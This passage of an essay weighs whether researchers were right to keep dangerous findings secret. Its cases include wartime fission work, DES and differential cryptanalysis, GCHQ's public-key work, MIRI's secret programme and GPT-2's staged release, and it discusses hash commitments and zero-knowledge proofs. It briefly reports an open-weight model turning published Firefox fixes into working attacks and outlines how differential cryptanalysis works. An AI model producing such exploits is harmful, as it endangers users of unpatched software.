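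They were writing mainly about deliberate misuse but thought the same reasoning could cover carelessness. With a faster training method, the concern is developers who would build stronger systems without taking enough care. The leading companies may already have the method, and a hobbyist lacks the chips to benefit from it. The Goldilocks zone would then contain well-funded developers who are a few months behind the leaders and could use the method almost at once. Safety researchers would gain only if the method helped them control AI systems, and faster training usually wouldn't do that by itself.

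Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected one of the reasons Joliot's team had for publishing in 1939, that somebody else would do so anyway. They thought researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Researchers should still consider whether a dangerous rival might discover the idea independently, but not whether a less careful colleague might publish it. This is a sound rule for a field that can coordinate, but a small group that can't influence anyone else's decision may give up the benefits of publishing and see the idea come out anyway.

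Their software flaw example is less reassuring now. On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. The framework can account for this because it includes the time a remedy takes to reach people. In 2020 that delay seemed short enough to be safe, but an attacker with a downloadable model can now exploit it, so software makers have a reason to deliver a fix before publishing the details.

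## Whether later evidence proved the secret-keepers right

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework is for deciding whether to publish a result. Checking that decision years later is harder. If physicists hide a measurement and the enemy never builds a bomb, the measurement may have been vital, or the enemy may have failed for some other reason. The outcome can be the same even if the hidden measurement was worthless.

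To judge whether a group was right to keep a secret, outsiders need a record, made at the time and later released, of what the group hid and why. Without one, the group can improve the story afterwards. Outsiders also need to know what rivals had already worked out, since hiding a fact from people who already know it achieves nothing. Finally, they need a believable account of what publication would have changed. This is usually the weak point because it describes events that never happened.

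Saying that the secret-keepers were right may mean that they chose well with the information they had, or that their silence prevented harm. Only the second meaning counts as vindication in hindsight, because a decision can be sensible and still make no difference, like insuring a house that never burns down.

### The carbon measurement

A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, because slow neutrons are better at splitting uranium. The main candidates in 1940 were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains the rare hydrogen isotope deuterium. Enrico Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, and George Pegram persuaded Fermi to withhold the measurement.

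In January 1941 the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen reported that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. German researchers turned to heavy water and never got enough of it. Weart therefore thought that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. He added that Soviet physicists did not seriously consider carbon at first either, and that the French and British also preferred deuterium. The Allies captured the German reports, including Bothe and Jensen's, so historians have unusually good evidence of what the Germans knew.

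The usual explanation for Bothe's result is that he left air gaps between the graphite bricks and overlooked traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024), by a team led by Patrick Park of Princeton University, disputes this. It reports that American and German physicists both used an incorrect figure for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, so neither Fermi's results nor Bothe's can be taken at face value. The Americans' real advantage was their raw material, exceptionally pure petroleum coke, and the journal EPJ notes that their programme had abundant high-purity graphite. The Siemens graphite that Bothe tested contained more boron than any that Fermi considered, so Bothe was right that it was impractical, even though his measurement was flawed.

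If the Germans had read Fermi's figure for neutron absorption in graphite in 1940, they might have wondered why their own was so much higher and looked for purer graphite. But the German physicist Wilhelm Hanle independently worked out in 1941 that boron could explain such readings. Army officials still preferred heavy water, which a plant in occupied Norway could supply, because purifying graphite was expensive. Some historians go further and argue that Germany never started a bomb programme, only a research project on nuclear power that could have led to one.

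Pegram's decision looks sound given what he knew in 1940, when he couldn't have guessed the quality of German graphite. The claim that it changed the war is much weaker than it seemed in 1976. At most, the decision probably deprived the Germans of an early hint.

### The plutonium papers

Louis Turner's withheld paper predicted plutonium, and Weart called it a possible "essential clue for the Germans and others". The *Physical Review* printed it in 1946 with its original date.

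The Germans soon had the main idea of Turner's paper without needing to see it. In July 1940, about two months after Turner sent the paper to Leo Szilard, the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the German army that a reactor could produce a new element usable as an explosive. He expected the element to be neptunium, the first product of Turner's process, rather than plutonium, the second. The army never built a reactor that could make use of the idea.

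The closest comparison is the neptunium letter that Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published in June 1940. It concerned the same process, and Soviet physicists overlooked it. Turner's paper might have been harder to miss, since its title referred to atomic energy and he said outright that the new element should split. Still, the Soviet oversight suggests that published clues can do less harm than the people who recognise them expect.

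Withholding Szilard's own paper of February 1940, on reactor design, protected even less. According to Weart, groups in France, Germany and the Soviet Union had also concluded by then that a reactor would work with a suitable moderator, and none had published. Szilard's detailed calculations might have saved them effort, but the idea wouldn't have been new to them. He also persuaded Anderson to hold back a doctoral thesis, already in proof, on how uranium absorbs neutrons.

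The best case for secrecy in 1940 comes from Britain. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235. The figure was far too low, but it convinced officials that a bomb was feasible. They sent their memorandum straight to the government and never tried to publish it. German scientists seem never to have produced an equivalent analysis, and a clear account of how small a bomb could be might have persuaded the German army to ask for a bomb. Historians still argue about how much Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist, understood. If the sceptics are right that he understood little, this secret met the test, because Germany lacked the idea and had the means to start acting on it.

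### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s a banking customer asked IBM to protect messages between cash machines and a central computer. In 1977 the resulting cipher became a US government standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). IBM published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design. Because the NSA had advised IBM, many outsiders suspected a "trap door", a hidden weakness the agency could exploit. They also complained that the key was too short.

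The unexplained part was a set of eight lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. DES passes a message through them in sixteen rounds, mixing in part of the secret key each time. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a new attack on such ciphers. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a known way. DES mixes in the key by a kind of addition, and adding the same key to both messages leaves their difference unchanged, so the attacker can follow it without knowing the key. S-boxes turn some input differences into particular output differences more often than chance would. In the first S-box, for example, one input difference produces the same output difference in 8 of the 32 possible pairs. With enough pairs of messages, the attacker can use these biases to work out the key.

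Biham and Shamir found that DES resisted their attack, differential cryptanalysis. They needed about 160 trillion chosen messages, far more than an attacker could realistically get a bank to encrypt. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explained why. He had belonged to the IBM team, which knew the attack by 1974 and designed the S-boxes, the cipher's substitution tables, to withstand it. One rule was that an input difference could produce the same output difference in no more than 8 of the 32 pairs. Each S-box that the difference passed through therefore cut the attacker's chance of success by at least a factor of four, and other rules forced the difference through many S-boxes. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the rules and the attack secret, because publishing the rules would have revealed an attack that worked against many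 other ciphers.

Coppersmith acknowledged that he had an interest in defending his own design, but Biham and Shamir, who had no such interest, demonstrated the strength of the S-boxes before he explained it. Their work gave the secret-keepers unusually strong outside support, and it is good evidence that IBM and the NSA had not planted a weakness in the tables.

Later evidence does not show that IBM and the NSA were right to hide differential cryptanalysis. Coppersmith's reason was that publication would have reduced the American advantage over other countries in cryptography. To weigh that, an outsider would need to know which foreign ciphers, if any, the NSA broke with the method. The harm from secrecy is easier to see. In the 1980s the Japanese company NTT designed a cipher called FEAL, and researchers broke versions of it with differential methods in 1988 and 1990. If IBM had published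 its design rules in 1977, NTT's designers could have defended against the attack.

The critics were right about the DES key. IBM wanted 64 bits and the NSA asked for 48, according to documents cited in Corrigan-Gibbs's *Keeping Secrets* (Stanford Magazine, 2014), and they settled on 56. In 1979 Bobby Inman publicly called the accusation that the NSA had tampered with DES to weaken it "totally false", a statement the article describes as misleading, if not incorrect. The documents took about thirty years to come out.

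Critics estimated in the 1970s that a machine to find DES keys by trying them all would cost about $9 million. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built one for less than $250,000. The machine tried 88 billion keys a second and found the right one in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possibilities. At that speed, trying all the 56-bit keys would have taken nine and a half days. Trying all the 48-bit keys would have taken 53 minutes, and all the 64-bit keys more than six and a half years.

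While the design reasons stayed secret, cryptographers outside IBM and the NSA had no good way to tell that the suspicion about the S-boxes was wrong and the one about the key was right, because the agency was silent about both.

### Public-key cryptography in Britain

The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* notes that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman knew nothing of the secret British work on public-key methods. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, disclosed it only in 1997. James Ellis proved in 1970 that such a system was possible, Clifford Cocks found a practical one three years later, and Malcolm Williamson later found the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman published.

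GCHQ's claim to have invented public key cryptography was hard to check at first. Campbell's *Going to War over Prime Numbers* reported in 1999 that the agency had put retyped papers on the internet and would not provide copies of the originals. Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, called this "thoroughly unsatisfactory" because somebody could have improved the wording or the dates. Diffie nevertheless accepted that others had invented his idea in parallel. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography* reported that the agency's director published two of Ellis's 1970 reports in March 2016 to accompany a speech at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Baker (2016), in *UK GCHQ finally declassifies Ellis papers on public key crypto*, asked when the NSA would release the rest of the work of Claude Shannon,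 the founder of information theory.

*The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, which Ellis wrote for his colleagues after retiring, makes the British claim more believable because it includes things a boaster would have left out. Ellis admitted that his number theory was too weak to find a practical system, credited Williamson with a method often attributed to Ellis himself, and wrote that nobody inside the agency had anticipated the knapsack system of Ralph Merkle and Hellman. Inman's claim that the NSA had public-key methods in the early 1970s had no such support. Campbell wrote that nobody had ever verified it, and suspected that the Americans had only heard about the British work.

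GCHQ therefore had a real secret and, eventually, a decent record of it. It is less clear whether anyone benefited from the secrecy. Ellis believed that cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know as little as possible about it, but Campbell pointed out that the agency left the discovery unused. Williamson had written that he was in "an embarrassing position" because he had come to doubt the whole theory, and that he needed help from somebody who knew more number theory. He could ask only people with clearances, whereas an academic could have asked the best mathematicians in the world.

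Outsiders put the idea to work quickly. A designer of American equipment for verifying arms control treaties told Campbell that he first read about digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, in *Scientific American* and started using them immediately. By 1986 the RSA algorithm was running in monitoring boxes around a Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. A defender of the secrecy could answer that publishing the idea in 1973 would also have offered the Soviet Union better ciphers.

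Cryptography is the one case where the feared publication happened, so people could watch for the harm. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs decades later that foreign users had adopted the new cryptography much more slowly than he expected, and that the damage was less dramatic than he had feared. "You had a supply but no demand for it," he said. He added that, knowing what he knew now, he would have asked how soon the academics could make their systems available to protect American companies. His agency's losses are still secret, so outsiders have to take his word. But he had nothing obvious to gain from admitting that he had overestimated the danger.

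### MIRI's secret programme and GPT-2

In December 2020, MIRI admitted that its secret programme had made limited progress. Nate Soares wrote that the part he was most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He described it as an attempt to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the trial-and-adjustment method that trains nearly all modern systems (quoted in MIRI, 2020). He didn't know whether it failed because of poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or flaws in the theory, and some colleagues kept trying to rescue it.

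Most of MIRI's other research was also secret by default in 2020, and the organisation warned that its public work did not represent the whole. It does not seem to have published a full account of the failed programme since. A MIRI employee later said, as a personal view, that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

The failure of MIRI's research programme doesn't settle whether its secrecy was justified, because researchers can fail to make AI safe and still discover ways to make it more powerful. Some indirect evidence suggests that MIRI discovered little of that kind, or at least nothing that others needed. AI systems improved enormously after 2020 through gradient descent, the approach that MIRI's programme was trying to avoid. Its ideas for a different kind of AI might still have opened another route, perhaps a faster one. Outsiders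 can't tell without seeing those ideas, and even someone who read the files might struggle to judge how machine learning researchers would have used them.

Soares also reported solving the original version of one of MIRI's open problems, which concerned how an AI system could trust a successor that reasons as it does. He did not publish the solution at the time, so sceptics could not check it. At least one admirer believed him, and may well have been right to.

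OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 is easier to assess, because the company withheld the full model only temporarily. It released the smallest version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full version, about twelve times the size of the first, in November. By then the two Brown University students had released their own model of the same size. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

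That finding was ambiguous, since the delay might have prevented misuse or there might have been little to prevent. The full release gave better evidence, because anyone could then run the model and the feared flood of fake news written by GPT-2 did not arrive. OpenAI seems to have overestimated the danger of this model. Some supporters defended the staged release mainly as practice for a time when a model really would be dangerous. That defense is reasonable, but it makes the decision almost impossible to prove wrong.

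### Which secrets people remember

Fission is a famous case of scientific secrecy because it turned out to matter. Szilard's secret patent of the 1930s covered chain reactions by mechanisms that don't work. If nobody had later discovered fission, historians would have little reason to mention him, and nobody would cite him as a precedent.

The effect on the record can be large. Suppose a hundred groups each hide an idea and only five of the ideas are really dangerous. If historians write about all five and only one of the other ninety-five, secrecy will appear justified in five of the six recorded cases, or 83 per cent, when the true rate is 5 per cent. The ideas that the former Conjecture researcher heard described as extremely dangerous, and later recognised from old papers, belong with the ninety-five, which historians mostly leave out.

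Memory can also be biased the other way. Ellis explained that agencies normally release cryptographic secrets only after establishing that there is nothing more to gain from keeping them. An agency that follows this rule will release its stale secrets and keep the ones that still work, so outsiders will see too few successes. They will also never hear about a dangerous idea that its discoverer hid and nobody else found. It is hard to say which bias is bigger, but both make counting well-known cases a poor way to estimate how often private secrecy is justified.

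### Why silence should not change anyone's mind

Suppose an outsider thinks that 30 per cent of secretive research groups have sound work, meaning results that are real and dangerous enough to hide. Out of 1,000 such groups, 300 would have sound work and 700 would not. If 95 per cent of the sound groups publish nothing, 285 of them are silent. The unsound groups sincerely believe that their ideas are dangerous too, so 95 per cent of them, or 665, are also silent. Of the 950 silent groups, 285 have sound work, which is still 30 per cent.

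The general rule is Bayes' theorem in the form that uses odds:

odds after seeing silence = odds before × (chance of silence if sound ÷ chance of silence if unsound)

When the two chances are equal, the fraction is one and the odds stay the same. An admirer is then wrong to treat a group's silence as a sign of responsibility, as is a critic who treats it as a sign that the group has nothing to disclose. Both can keep their earlier opinions, but need to base them on something else, such as the group's earlier published work.

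Sound groups might be more likely than unsound ones to let slip some checkable sign of ability over the years, such as the answer to a problem that other people set. In that case, silence is some evidence that a group's work is unsound. If 20 per cent of sound groups and 5 per cent of unsound groups reveal such a sign, 240 sound groups and 665 unsound ones remain silent. Even after years of waiting, the share of silent groups with sound work falls only from 30 to about 27 per cent.

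A real test would have a much bigger effect. If 60 per cent of 300 sound groups could satisfy an independent examiner, but only 5 per cent of 700 unsound groups could, then 180 sound groups and 35 unsound ones would pass. An outsider could then be about 84 per cent confident that a group that passed was sound. These percentages are invented, but the reasoning holds for others. The test's value depends on how hard it would be for a group without a real secret to produce the evidence.

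### How to prove a secret later

Scientists have long had ways to keep a discovery secret and later prove when they made it. In 1676 Robert Hooke published an anagram of his law of springs, and revealed the solution two years later. Frédéric Joliot's team, which had refused Szilard's pact in the spring of 1939, deposited a sealed account of its work on nuclear chain reactions with the French Academy of Sciences that October, after war had begun. The academy opened it after the war. Szilard's plan to have journals hold papers without printing them would have worked in much the same way.

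Digital fingerprints now do this without an academy. A hash function makes one by turning a document of any length into a short string of characters (64 for the widely used SHA-256). Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string, or to find a second document with the same string. Once the document is public, anyone can recompute the string and check that it matches. The researcher should add some random text before computing the string, because otherwise a rival who suspects what the document says could hash a few guesses and see whether one matches.

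A researcher can still cheat by committing to fifty contradictory predictions and later revealing only the correct one. To prevent this, researchers can number their commitments in public and promise to open all of them by a certain date, including the wrong ones. Someone also has to write the predictions down and keep the files safe. Conjecture preferred to share secrets by word of mouth, which protects against leaks but leaves fewer written records to hash.

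Anthropic and OpenAI could use this method for the encryption flaws they reported to the US government in 2026. If they published hashes of their dated reports, historians could check the companies' account once everybody has replaced the vulnerable systems.

A document with a published hash might still contain nonsense. A researcher can sometimes show that a secret result is real with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces other people that a statement is true without revealing why. An identification method that the American government briefly put under a secrecy order in 1987 was an early relative of these proofs. In March 2026 researchers at Google announced that a quantum computer with fewer than half a million physical qubits, the basic components of such a machine, could break the kind of cryptography that protects Bitcoin. Earlier estimates were far higher. The researchers withheld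 the circuits, which are the detailed instructions for the attack, but let other experts check the central claim by publishing a zero-knowledge proof that circuits of the stated size did the calculation correctly.

Proving a result without revealing it works well for mathematics and code, because a computer can check whether a circuit gives the right answers. It would be much harder for the training methods that AI safety researchers usually want to hide. To prove that a secret method trains a better model, a researcher would have to run the training inside the proof system, where every calculation takes far more computing power. A proof also carries the hazard Nick Bostrom described, that rivals who learn something is possible will search for it with more confidence. Google accepted that risk because it wanted people to replace the old cryptography. A safety group with a faster way to train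 AI would have no such reason, so it would do better to publish a hash of the file that describes its method, without saying what the file contains.

Trusted reviewers can examine work that no proof system can handle. In 2016, before MIRI adopted its nondisclosure policy, its funder Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research especially difficult to evaluate and set up a fairly extensive review of five of the results MIRI considered its best. It then gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the research. A similar panel could read secret work and publish only its verdict on whether the results were new and correct and whether they might make AI stronger. The verdict would be more convincing if outsiders chose the panel and included people who doubted that the field needed secrecy. But each added reviewer could leak the work. Open Philanthropy's experience also suggests that experts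 may disagree about what a theoretical result is worth even when they can read everything.

No hash, proof or panel can establish what would have happened if the group had published. The group could get closer to an answer by including a forecast in the sealed document of the year by which someone else will find the idea and what will change when they do. Other people will find many hidden ideas independently, as Diffie and Hellman did, and then anyone can compare the forecast with events. A group whose forecasts were repeatedly too alarming, as Inman thought his had been, would have a reason to publish more. The predicted effects of ideas that nobody else found would remain untested, although secrecy might have done the most good in those cases.
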